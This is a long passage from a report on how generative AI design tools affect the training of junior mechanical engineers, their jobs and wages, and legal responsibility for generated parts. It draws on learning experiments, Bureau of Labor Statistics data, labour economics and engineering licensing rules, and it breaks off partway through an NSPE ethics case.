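When a tool produces the first model, the junior engineer no longer makes the decisions that supervisors and machinists correct. Her supervisor can still mark up the drawing and the part can still crack, but she didn't choose the corner radius and can't explain it. She may paste the supervisor's comment into her next request and get a corrected part without learning what was wrong. If the tool's manufacturing rules prevent sharp corners, the machinist has no reason to call her about them.

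The traditional route had gaps too. *The Impact of Manufacturing Process Awareness on Computer-Aided Design* (Nikitin, Mueller and Murphy, 2025) cites industry surveys that found new graduates knew too little about manufacturing, and efforts to improve their training go back at least to the 1990s. The paper's experiment involved 106 second-year students. Some spent 15 minutes watching a machine mill, turn or 3D-print a part and then modeled it from a drawing, while others modeled it without a demonstration.

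Students who had watched the 3D printer needed more modeling steps than those who had seen no demonstration, although the researchers had expected the demonstrations to make modeling more efficient. The number of steps doesn't show whether someone can design a part that is easy to make, so shop visits may still be useful. But a short demonstration probably can't replace having a machinist reject one's own design.

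### Programmers learning a new library

The most detailed evidence on skill formation with AI comes from programming. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the unfavorable result goes against the company's interest.

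Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs. Everyone had the instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Afterward, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which are the skills someone needs to check AI-written code.

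The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15 percentage points. The averages in Anthropic's summary are slightly further apart, at 50% with AI and 67% without. The 4.15-point gap is 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did worse than about 77% of the people without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

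The gap was largest on debugging questions. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group. Many were typos, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to learn the concept to fix those. This resembles the junior engineer's phone call from the machinist. However, Shen and Tamkin did not control how many errors people ran into, so they can't be sure that fixing errors caused the better scores.

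They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
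| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the first and last rows both let the AI write the program, but only one group then tried to understand it. Its extra questions took less than five minutes. If the same is true of design, a junior engineer could have an AI generate a bracket and still learn from it by asking why each strut is there.

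But only two people scored 86%, and participants chose how to use the assistant. More curious or capable programmers may both ask better questions and do better on quizzes, so telling everyone to ask questions might help less than the table suggests. Effort alone did not seem to matter much, since people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

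*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, tested whether the design of an AI tool changes how much people learn. It was later published in a journal as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

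During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others had either GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. For each problem, teachers gave GPT Tutor the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

This table shows the estimated scores out of 100, after adjusting for students' earlier grades and other differences:

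| | Notes and textbook | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base improved school students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points out of 100. Shen and Tamkin also describe their result as a 17% reduction, but the effect on their programmers was larger, at about 0.74 standard deviations compared with about 0.2 for the school students.

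Bastani and colleagues think the students did worse on the exam because they had used the AI as a "crutch." The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but if its wrong answers were the cause, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it usually got wrong. The researchers found no clear pattern of this kind for errors in reasoning and only a weak one for errors in arithmetic. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but if Bastani and colleagues are right, better answers would not solve the problem.

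Students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they had not. This is a problem for any employer who asks junior engineers whether a tool is helping them learn.

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and avoided nearly all the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students with a textbook. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found that AI hints can teach mathematics. In that study of 274 people, those who received hints from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those who got no help. This was a less demanding comparison than Bastani's, in which the control group had notes and textbooks.

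### What carries over to engineering

The same mechanism probably applies to junior engineers. Someone who receives a finished bracket design has less reason to work out where the forces go, just as the students had less reason to work out the answer. The size of the effect is much harder to predict.

Programming gives faster feedback than mechanical design. A programmer who misunderstands the Python library Trio often gets an error message within seconds, but CAD software gives no warning about a pocket with sharp corners. Junior engineers who model by hand therefore learn from many of their mistakes only if somebody points them out. A firm with attentive supervisors and a machine shop next door may lose a lot of training when it switches to generated parts, while one that sends its drawings to a distant supplier and never hears back may lose less.

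Both experiments measured learning immediately after practice, but engineers develop judgement over years. A junior engineer might catch up on later projects or fall further behind. Both also used chat assistants that are now old. Shen and Tamkin did not test AI agents, but they expect agents to be worse for learning because agents require even less from the user.

GPT Tutor would be difficult to copy for new designs because it relied on a correct solution to every problem, and a new bracket, for example, has no known correct solution. A company could try the same approach with old parts, since it already knows which ones failed and why.

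### Students in engineering courses

*Impact of AI-assisted Computer-Aided Manufacturing Interfaces on Engineering Students’ CNC Programming Skills* (Lesser and Ghazinejad, 2026) describes the closest experiment in engineering, in which students at the University of California, San Diego, learned to plan milling toolpaths, the routes a cutter follows through the material. All had already taken a short machining course. One group planned the toolpaths manually in Fusion with tutorials, and the other used CAM Assist, a program that generates them automatically.

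Over three weekly meetings, both groups learned to make and inspect parts. Then they looked for problems in two prepared Fusion files containing about 26 mistakes, omissions and inefficiencies. The AI users found an average of 7 problems, compared with 4.5 for the others, although Lesser and Ghazinejad had expected the AI users to understand less.

This may be because the AI group had to correct the program's mistakes during training, while the manual group followed an expert's instructions and had less to correct. The benefit may therefore come from practice at finding errors rather than from using AI. The result is still encouraging for future supervisors, because much of their work will be correcting generated designs.

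The AI users also proposed six changes that would have made the toolpaths worse, compared with one in the other group. Their scores varied much more, so some of them may have learned little. Students most often found collisions that the simulation flags automatically. Few noticed when the toolpaths left out a feature entirely, such as a hole that did not go all the way through, which is like overlooking a missing load case. Lesser and Ghazinejad describe the study as a work in progress and don't state how many students took part, so it is hard to tell how reliable the difference is.

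No published test seems to compare CAD or spatial skills between students who learned with generative tools and students who learned without them. *The Effectiveness of AI Language Models as Tutors for Spatial Visualization Training* (2026) examines how well AI models solve spatial problems and explain their answers, not how much students learn from them. *Improving Spatial Reasoning in CAD and BIM Education through 3D Printing Integration* (2026) compares a CAD class that used 3D printing with an earlier class that did not. Teachers could study generative tools the same way, although students from different years may differ for other reasons.

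Other studies rely on what students report or hand in. *Educational impacts of generative artificial intelligence on learning and performance* (2025) surveyed 148 engineering students in China. More than half thought AI had improved their learning efficiency, initiative and creativity, and nearly half thought it had improved their independent thinking. Given the results of the Turkish experiment, these self-reports are weak evidence of learning.

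*Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) reports a decline in architecture students' general belief in their own creative ability after using AI, along with possible benefits for those who started out as weaker designers. It suggests alternating phases of work with and without AI, and asking students to distinguish their own contributions from the AI's.

In *To Use or to Refuse*, Willems, Khan and colleagues (2025) studied a first-year design course with about 500 students in Singapore. They asked teams to record when they used AI as a tool, treated it as a teammate or refused it. One team gave the same prompt to four AI models and looked for disagreements. Another designed its product by hand because it found AI designs too generic. A third team, all new to coding, had AI do the debugging. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who did this had the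 lowest quiz scores.

The evidence comes from 13 team logs and 8 competition entries. The teams volunteered, some to get software credits. Willems and colleagues did not test what students could do without AI. The logs show that some beginners can decide sensibly when to refuse AI, but not that the course improved their engineering.

### What repeated runs can teach

Generative tools might also teach things that juniors used to learn slowly. One designer told Saadi and Yang about taking time to change the inputs and see what happens, even when the tool gives the right answer immediately. Others found by running the tool repeatedly that a single limit was driving the whole design.

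Suppose an engineer sets a minimum thickness of 3 millimeters and the software generates a bracket weighing 600 grams. She lowers the load by 20% and the bracket loses only 10 grams. She restores the load, lowers the minimum thickness to 2 millimeters, and it loses 150 grams. She now knows that the bracket's weight depends mainly on the thickness limit and hardly at all on the strength required. If the limit came from a casting supplier, she might ask whether another process allows thinner walls. Without the software, she would have had to redesign the bracket by hand for each comparison, which a junior engineer with a deadline probably wouldn't do.

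Saadi and Yang conclude that traditional methods can't give designers this kind of understanding. That seems too strong, since their interviews included no comparison with traditional design. An engineer can also vary one dimension of a parametric model and repeat the FEA, though this explores fewer shapes. An engineer learns nothing from repeated runs about a limit that nobody entered, such as room for a wrench.

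The interviewees were also experienced designers. One said that people still need to learn traditional CAD and have some background in engineering and manufacturing, because the optimizer is "another layer" on top of those skills. A beginner might run the same comparison and not think to ask where the 3 millimeters came from.

In *Using Topology Optimization in an Undergraduate Classroom Setting*, mechanical engineering students first removed material from a structure by trial and error, checking each version with finite element analysis. They then optimized the same structure with software, which was faster and produced much better designs. The comparison measured the students' designs, not what they learned, but working in this order lets students compare their own guesses about where to remove material with the optimizer's answer.

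### Newcomers with a guide

Gmeiner and colleagues looked at how a more experienced person can help. In the second part of their research, six newcomers worked with guides who had used the same tools in the first part. Three newcomers designed the ship-engine bracket in Fusion, and three designed a bicycle bottle holder from a shape-changing material with another AI tool. The guides had no script, so the researchers could see what they did naturally:

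- They gave step-by-step instructions for entering settings.
- They listened for phrases such as "I don't know" or "I assume" and offered help at those moments.
- They asked whether a generated design was what the newcomer had wanted.
- They suggested other ways to reach a goal, and sometimes a different goal.
- They drew on the shared screen or pointed at the part they were discussing.

In one session, a 19-year-old student couldn't stop the software from putting material where a bolt had to go. His guide, a contractor with more than 30 years of experience, told him to make the keep-out zone "really long" so that the bolt would always have a path. The student said afterward that he had not considered the basic questions his guide raised about how the part could be made. This is much like a traditional mark-up, except that the correction came while the student was setting up the problem.

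The study can't show whether guidance improved the designs because it had no comparable group of newcomers without guides. The guided participants also had a 50-minute limit on the later part of the task, while those in the first study could take as long as they liked. Nobody tested the newcomers without help afterward. The high school students with GPT Base also did well while they had help. The later experiment with voice assistants had a control group, but the researchers again judged designs made with help.

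The contractor's bracket had failed in the first study, yet the researchers judged that he understood the task and the tool well enough to guide others. He clearly knew how to make room for a bolt, but a guide who has misunderstood how the software applies loads could pass that mistake on. A newcomer would have little reason to doubt someone with 30 years of experience.

### What to teach, and in what order

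Engineering teachers are starting to give more attention to checking results, specifying requirements and understanding failure. In *Use of AI as a Design Aid* (2026), students in a senior machine design course designed a gear train and evaluated the AI tools they used. Lesser and Ghazinejad's search for planted errors could be a regular exercise as well as a test.

Woolman, who teaches engineering design at the University of Southampton, wants students to learn about requirements by talking to the people who will use a product instead of relying on an AI model's data, which may be out of date. He wants them to learn about failure by studying how well existing designs work, and by making and breaking things in a workshop. He would also keep teaching sketching, CAD and engineering drawing, including practice in checking drawings. He calls this a familiar path to which teachers can add experiments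 with AI.

ABET, which accredits engineering programs in the United States, requires graduates to be able to use engineering judgment. It does not prescribe how many parts they must model to acquire it, so programs can teach it in different ways.

In *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) recommend AI tutors for technical foundations and people for design, ethics and professional judgment, which they think depend on knowledge that is hard to put into words. Their data are about 105,000 YouTube comments on AI-generated philosophical debates and engineering tutorials made by people. The comments show how viewers react to such videos but can't show whether AI tutors or people teach design better.

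The main objection to teaching students to check and specify designs instead of modeling them is that checking and specifying may require modeling experience. A student can't tell whether a pocket is easy to mill without knowing something about cutters. Woolman cites a warning from Jonathan Ive, then Apple's head designer, that students who rely on computers and never make anything can produce dreadful designs that "look really palatable."

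The objection is partly right. A teacher can explain in a minute that cutters are round. It is harder to teach someone to think of the cutter when looking at a finished housing that seems fine, and having had a housing rejected probably helps. The milling students' difficulty with missing features fits this view. But their experience also shows that practice correcting generated work can help people find errors, at least if they already know some machining. So beginners may need some modeling experience before they supervise, but not necessarily as much as earlier generations had.

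AI could also help with the modeling stage by checking students' work instead of doing it for them. *Improving CSWA Performance and CAD Proficiency through Automated Feedback and Iterative Design* (2026) describes a course that uses automated feedback on students' CAD models to prepare them for a basic certification exam in SolidWorks, a widely used CAD program. A similar tool for manufacturability could flag the sharp corners in the junior engineer's housing and prompt her to work out which cutter would fit. She would get the feedback in seconds and still have drawn the pocket herself.

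## Jobs, wages and who pays for training

A junior engineer who draws a housing learns from the work, and her employer gets a usable drawing whose value offsets part of the cost of training her. If software can produce the same drawing for a few dollars, the employer recovers less of that cost and has less reason to hire her. Little data exists on whether this is already happening in mechanical engineering. The best available guides are the changes in jobs and pay after CAD arrived, some economic theory, and newer evidence on young workers in other fields.

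### Drafters and mechanical engineers since 1990

Drafters turn engineers' and architects' sketches and calculations into technical drawings. They held about 326,000 US jobs in 1990 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1992) and 180,200 in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Drafters*, current edition), a drop of 45%. Mechanical engineers held 243,200 jobs in 2010 (*Mechanical Engineers*, archived page) and 298,500 in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Mechanical Engineers*, current edition).

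Most of the other figures in this table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some are from the Bureau's own publications, Bureau of Labor Statistics (2008) and *Drafters* (2025). Others are from copies of its numbers in Athens Technical College's *Drafting Technology*, a later catalog from the same college, and the career-site pages *Job Outlook for Drafters* and *Job Outlook for Mechanical Engineers*. The Bureau has changed its job categories and methods, so comparisons between distant years are rough.

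| Year | Drafters | Mechanical engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 326,000 | – |
| 2002 | 216,000 | – |
| 2006 | 253,000 | – |
| 2008 | 251,900 | – |
| 2010 | – | 243,200 |
| 2012 | 199,800 | – |
| 2016 | 207,700 | 288,800 |
| 2024 | 192,100 | – |
| 2025 | 180,200 | 298,500 |

Mechanical drafters, who draw machines and their parts, have lost the most jobs recently. In 2008 they held about 31% of drafting jobs, or roughly 78,000. By 2025 they held 42,100, a drop of 46%. Architectural and civil drafters lost only about 12% of their jobs over the same period, even though the housing crash hit building design especially hard. The recession probably explains much of the steep fall between 2008 and 2012, but it can't be the main reason mechanical drafting jobs never recovered.

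The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in drafting jobs to CAD and similar building-design software, which lets engineers and architects do much of the drafting themselves. Factory closures and sending drafting work abroad probably contributed too, and some people who do a drafter's work are now called designers. The job counts don't show how much each factor contributed.

CAD also took a long time to have this effect. In 1992 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that most workplaces that had installed CAD had not cut drafting jobs. A first drawing took almost as long on a screen as on paper, and people asked for more variations because they were easy to produce. Mostly drafters used CAD at that stage, and the larger losses came as engineers learned to use it. A few years without job losses would therefore be weak evidence that generative tools won't reduce employment.

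Drafters who kept their jobs earned slightly more than before, after inflation. The median full-time drafter earned about $25,900 in 1990, or roughly $64,000 in 2025 prices, and the median in 2025 was $68,090. Mechanical engineers' median pay rose from $78,160 in 2010 to $104,110 in 2025, but consumer prices rose by about 47%, so their pay lost roughly 10% of its purchasing power. Part of this decline may be because a growing occupation has more young people in it, and US universities produced many more mechanical engineering graduates during the 2010s.

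### What the official projections assume

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 11% more mechanical engineering jobs by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations, because factories will need engineers to integrate more complex automated machinery. It projects a 6% decline for mechanical drafters. The number of mechanical engineers grew by only about 3% between 2016 and 2025, so the projected growth would be a big acceleration.

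The Bureau's projections for drafters have been too optimistic. In 2008 it expected 4% growth over ten years, but by 2016 the number of drafters had fallen by 18%. It then expected 7% growth by 2026, but by 2025 the number had fallen by another 13%. In August 2025 it projected a loss of 600 drafting jobs over the following decade, and a year later its count was already 11,900 lower. Some of that last drop may be survey noise, but the errors are all in the same direction. For mechanical engineers, the 2010 projection was too low and the 2016 one will probably turn out too high.

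Even when the Bureau anticipates a technology, it can underestimate the effect on jobs. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, present the spread of digital cameras as a case where the agency correctly adjusted its model. It projected that jobs for photographic process workers would fall by about 24% between 2004 and 2014, but they fell by 67%.

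The Bureau of Labor Statistics has made few adjustments for AI in its engineering employment projections. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computing, the arts, business administration and legal services as the areas where it concentrated its changes. Machovec and colleagues expected AI to raise engineers' productivity about as much as earlier software did, and thought that regulation and the need for technical expertise would protect most engineering jobs. They used information from June 2024, almost two years before Autodesk connected its CAD software to Claude.

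The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The 11% projection is therefore best read as what might happen if AI changes engineering no faster than earlier software did.

The speed of automation matters because people need time to change occupations. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that, over four decades, automation spread slowly enough for workers changing occupations to absorb about two-thirds of the change in labor demand. The paper also models a case in which AI reaches the same scale by 2030. A mechanical drafter whose work disappeared over 20 years could retrain or retire, but would have far less time to do either if it disappeared over five.

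### Does automation remove the easy work or the expert work?

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect of automation on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. Most jobs combine easier and harder tasks, and an employer needs someone who can do the harder ones. If software takes over the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more skill and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If software takes over the harder tasks instead, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises.

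Autor and Thompson's main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks mostly lost their simpler tasks, and they became fewer and better paid. Inventory clerks lost more of their demanding tasks, and they became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across US occupations over about four decades. Although they measured the expertise a task required only indirectly, from the wording of official job descriptions, their theory explains why automation has often raised pay in shrinking occupations.

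Making the geometry is the expert part of a drafter's job. Text-to-CAD would let people without drafting training produce a model, so the theory predicts lower pay and more people doing the work, though many of them might be engineers or machinists who no longer need a drafter. For mechanical engineers, modeling a part they can already picture is one of the easier tasks. Removing it would leave setting the loads, choosing a design and checking it, which even people with 30 years of experience got wrong in the ship-engine study. For this case, the theory predicts fewer and better-paid engineers.

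Topology optimization is harder to classify because it also determines where the material should go, which used to take considerable skill. If the software eventually also sets up the loads and checks the result reliably, it will have taken over the engineer's expert tasks too, and pay could fall, even for engineers who gained from earlier tools.

The amount of work matters as well as its difficulty. Suppose a department spends 60 hours a week on modeling and 60 hours on loads, checking and decisions, which is enough work for three people. If software does all the modeling, the same designs provide work for only one and a half people, all of whom must be able to check a part. The department will keep three people only if it takes on twice as many designs.

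Neither occupation's record shows which case applies. Drafters became fewer and slightly better paid, as the theory predicts when automation removes easier work, but they also lost work to engineers. Engineers became more numerous and their pay did not keep up with prices, which looks like the opposite case. But generative design was too rare before 2025 to have caused this, and the rise in the number of graduates is a more likely cause.

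Autodesk, which sells these tools, makes both predictions in its marketing. Krenisky presents Fusion's connection to Claude as useful to people who have never used CAD. McGarry (2026), in *Will AI Reduce the Need for Highly Specialized CAD Skills?*, argues that AI will reduce the need for manual CAD work but make experienced engineers more valuable. Neither offers any data. Both could be right if beginners design phone stands and experts design seat brackets, but McGarry doesn't discuss how engineers would become experienced with less manual work to do.

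### What it costs to train a junior

Suppose a junior engineer costs a firm $80,000 a year and produces drafting worth $60,000. The firm is spending $20,000 a year to train her. Then a design tool takes over most of that drafting, and the value of her work falls to $10,000. Training her now costs the firm $70,000 a year.

The firm can earn this back later if a trained engineer produces more than she costs. In the table, training lasts three years and the firm gains $15,000 a year afterward. All the numbers are invented, and they don't include interest.

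| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the junior | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Value of her drafting | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Training cost per year | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Training cost over three years | $60,000 | $210,000 |
| Years needed afterward to earn it back | 4 | 14 |

Few firms can count on an engineer staying 14 years. If engineers typically stay six years after training, the firm earns back $90,000 and can afford to lose up to $30,000 a year while they learn. Training then loses money if a junior's work is worth less than $50,000 a year, so even a modest drop from $60,000 could lead the firm to stop training.

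A rival can also offer the trained engineer $5,000 more than she earns now and still gain $10,000 a year from her, without paying for her training. Each firm does best if other firms do the training, but if they all wait for each other, no engineers get trained.

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker distinguished training that is useful to only one employer from general training, which is useful to many. In a competitive labor market, a worker with general training can earn its full value anywhere, so the employer that trained her can't recover the cost. Becker concluded that workers pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

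This solution works in the example before the tool arrives, because the junior could accept $60,000 instead of $80,000 and treat the difference as tuition. With the tool, she would have to work for $10,000, less than the roughly $15,000 a full-time job pays at the federal minimum wage. Even if that were legal, few graduates could afford it.

In practice, firms often pay for general training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained in the late 1990s that employers can recover some of the cost when workers can't easily change jobs, or when other firms can't tell how good a worker is. The $15,000 gain in the example depends on this kind of friction. It gives firms a reason to train, but that reason weakens as the junior's work loses value.

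Engineers also learn things from colleagues that nobody has written down, such as which supplier's castings tend to have pores. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide models what happens if AI lets senior workers do without juniors. Output rises at first, but the next generation learns less. He roughly estimates that this could reduce US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, which would leave the economy about 1.5% to 10% smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. AI assistants that share expert knowledge with beginners could offset part of the loss, but they could also reduce beginners' incentive to learn by doing. These results come from a model of the whole economy and don't measure anything about engineers.

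The drafting example may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the junior keeps doing the work that has lost its value. If she used the tool to prepare and check parts, and saved senior engineers $50,000 worth of time, training her would cost $30,000 a year. But seniors could rely on her only if she checked well, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that beginners can. If firms stopped training, experienced engineers would eventually become more expensive, and training would look more attractive to firms that can keep their staff. The resulting shortage of engineers would take years to appear, though, and years to fix. A state engineering license, for example, generally requires at least four years of relevant work.

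Engineering has lost a training route before. In 1992 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still described drafting as a job in which beginners did routine work under close supervision and could become engineers if they took suitable college courses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), a report for the US Congress, had already predicted that people without degrees would find it harder to rise through the ranks. It cited a 1979 survey of manufacturing engineers in which 49% of all respondents, and 61% of those in their twenties, had at least a bachelor's degree.

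Universities took over much of the training, so students and taxpayers now pay for more of it. The United States did not run out of mechanical engineers, which is somewhat reassuring. But graduates then could still learn judgment on the job by modeling parts, and AI may now take over that modeling.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Most studies of AI and hiring start by ranking occupations by exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do or assist with. An exposed occupation may still grow, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that exposure is not a forecast of job losses. Its ranking suits mechanical design poorly because most of the underlying measures cover only language models, and the theoretical ones assume AI's abilities as of mid-2023.

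The best-known evidence of a drop in hiring comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. They compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at one company would not explain the result. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger also found in 2025 that US firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer juniors than similar firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

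The training calculation would predict this, but other causes are plausible. US interest rates began to rise in early 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change made software development more expensive. Job advertisements in some exposed occupations were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Comparing workers within firms doesn't fully rule out these causes, since a company that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers first.

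Other researchers have found little or no effect. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of US occupations was not changing unusually fast. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in exposed Danish occupations through 2024. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reported in 2026 that unemployment had not clearly risen among US workers in exposed occupations, but they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations.

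These results are compatible because beginners are a small part of the workforce, so a real drop in junior hiring could have little effect on the average worker or the mix of occupations. There is fairly good evidence that young people have had a harder time in occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. Much of the evidence also predates the agents of 2026, which can do far more of a junior's work.

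Evidence about engineers is scarce. The Daily Herald reported in 2026 that the number of US sales engineers, one of 18 exposed occupations, fell 13.2% between May 2022 and May 2025. But sales engineers sell technical products, and few of them design parts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main counts for mechanical engineers don't separate beginners from veterans, so a drop in junior hiring might not show up in them. The Bureau projects 17,800 openings for mechanical engineers each year, only about 3,400 of them from growth. The rest come from people who retire or change occupations, and a firm can leave such a job empty or give it to someone experienced.

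There was similar uncertainty in the early years of CAD. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1984 that new engineering graduates were struggling to find jobs, and blamed the recessions of the time. A Xerox recruiter who wanted engineers with specific experience said of applicants straight from school that "there's nothing for them." The number of mechanical engineers grew substantially in later decades, so a few bad years for graduates don't necessarily mean a technology has closed the profession to beginners.

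### The case for optimism

Grosser argues that AI will mainly help firms get more done with scarce talent. He expects one engineer to do what once took a team, and cites an estimate that 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs could be unfilled by 2030. He takes the figure from secondhand reports of a study by Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute. It covers manufacturing jobs of all kinds, so it doesn't show that design engineers are scarce enough for firms to adopt generative tools and still hire every graduate they find.

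Employers have predicted shortages of engineers before. In 1983 an electronics industry group forecast that the United States would lack 113,000 electrical and computer engineers by 1987. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that employment analysts generally considered such employer surveys unreliable. The National Science Foundation, using broader data, expected a shortage of electrical engineers only if the economy grew and defense spending was high. The Bureau's projections can't show whether a shortage is coming, because its method assumes that the supply of workers will match demand.

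Pay is probably a better test of scarcity. If mechanical engineers had been scarce since 2010, employers should have bid up their pay, but their median wage fell by about 10% after inflation. This doesn't rule out shortages in particular specialties or regions.

The stronger argument is that companies do more design work when design becomes cheaper. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested in 1984 that CAD could have this effect. Chrysler did not expect its wider use of CAD to create more jobs for engineers and designers, but planned to spend the time it saved on other work, such as tooling and product testing. A manager at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney said that designing an engine took about as long as it had in 1956, because engines had become so much more complex. Engineers who use generative tools might likewise test more load cases or design a separate bracket for each version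 of a car.

It is less clear that this would keep everyone employed. Suppose design makes up 5% of a product's cost. If software halves the cost of design, the product becomes only 2.5% cheaper, which is unlikely to double sales. Most of the extra work would have to come from firms that choose to design more variants or improve each product further. The same report described an aerospace company that expected to need up to a third fewer engineering and technical staff after automating.

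Wider access to design could also create work for engineers. A small workshop that could never afford a drafter might describe a jig (a fixture that holds a part in place) to an AI model and have a usable design that afternoon. Some of these workshops will eventually want something that carries a dangerous load, and will need an experienced engineer to check it. If firms have cut back on training by then, experienced engineers could be scarce and expensive while recent graduates can't find work.

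## Legal and professional responsibility for generated designs

When a generated part fails and injures someone, the company that made the product usually pays. The engineer who approved the part may lose their license, if the work required one. The software maker can often rely on its contract to limit its liability. Lawmakers wrote few of these rules with generated designs in mind. No court or licensing board seems to have published a ruling against an engineer over an AI-generated part, although settlements and private warnings would leave no public record.

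### Who pays when a part breaks

Suppose a company sells a machine with a bracket that its engineer designed for a third of the real load, and the bracket breaks and injures a customer's employee. In the United States, the employee can sue the manufacturer under product liability law. Many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and generative tools may make such a design easier to find. A company that generated 80 brackets and chose the lightest might have to explain in court why it rejected a sturdier one.

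A manufacturer is generally liable for its employees' mistakes, so an engineer who enters the wrong load rarely pays damages personally. An independent consultant is more likely to be held personally liable. A court would compare the consultant's work with that of a reasonably careful engineer, who would have checked the loads.

Software makers usually limit their liability in the license agreement. In 1993 the contractor M.A. Mortenson prepared a hospital bid with Timberline's estimating software, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Washington's Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the license limited Mortenson's claim to what it had paid for the software. A third party injured by a design has not agreed to the license, but US courts have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law. The injured person would also have to show that the software was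 defective. In the case of the bracket, that would be hard if the program had divided the engineer's force among the three bolt holes as its documentation described.

### Responsible charge

US states license engineers, who seal the drawings they take responsibility for. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template from the national council of state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. The California Business and Professions Code states that its version of the phrase does not refer to financial liability. Responsible charge therefore determines who may seal a drawing and whom a board can discipline, but financial liability depends on other law.

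In its position statement on responsible charge, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects the engineer to take part from conception to completion and does not accept a review of finished drawings as enough. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* instead lists the acts that show control, such as choosing the method, setting quality controls, reviewing designs and correcting errors.

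An engineer who sets the loads for an optimizer, rejects some results and edits the chosen one would probably meet both definitions. An engineer who first sees a text-to-CAD part when a colleague asks for a seal on it would not meet NSPE's definition, even after a good review. That engineer might not meet Oregon's either, because under the rule an engineer should do substantially everything on its list.

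North Carolina's licensing board goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which require a licensee to be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program. Taken literally, this could rule out much generative design, since nobody can work out hundreds of thousands of element densities by hand. A more workable reading is that the engineer must be able to design a part for the same job and show independently that the generated one is strong enough.

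### NSPE's ethics opinion on AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these ideas in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. It concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor had reviewed the engineer's reports until retiring. The engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure.

The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions in the plans, and safety features missing that local regulations required. The board considered three questions:

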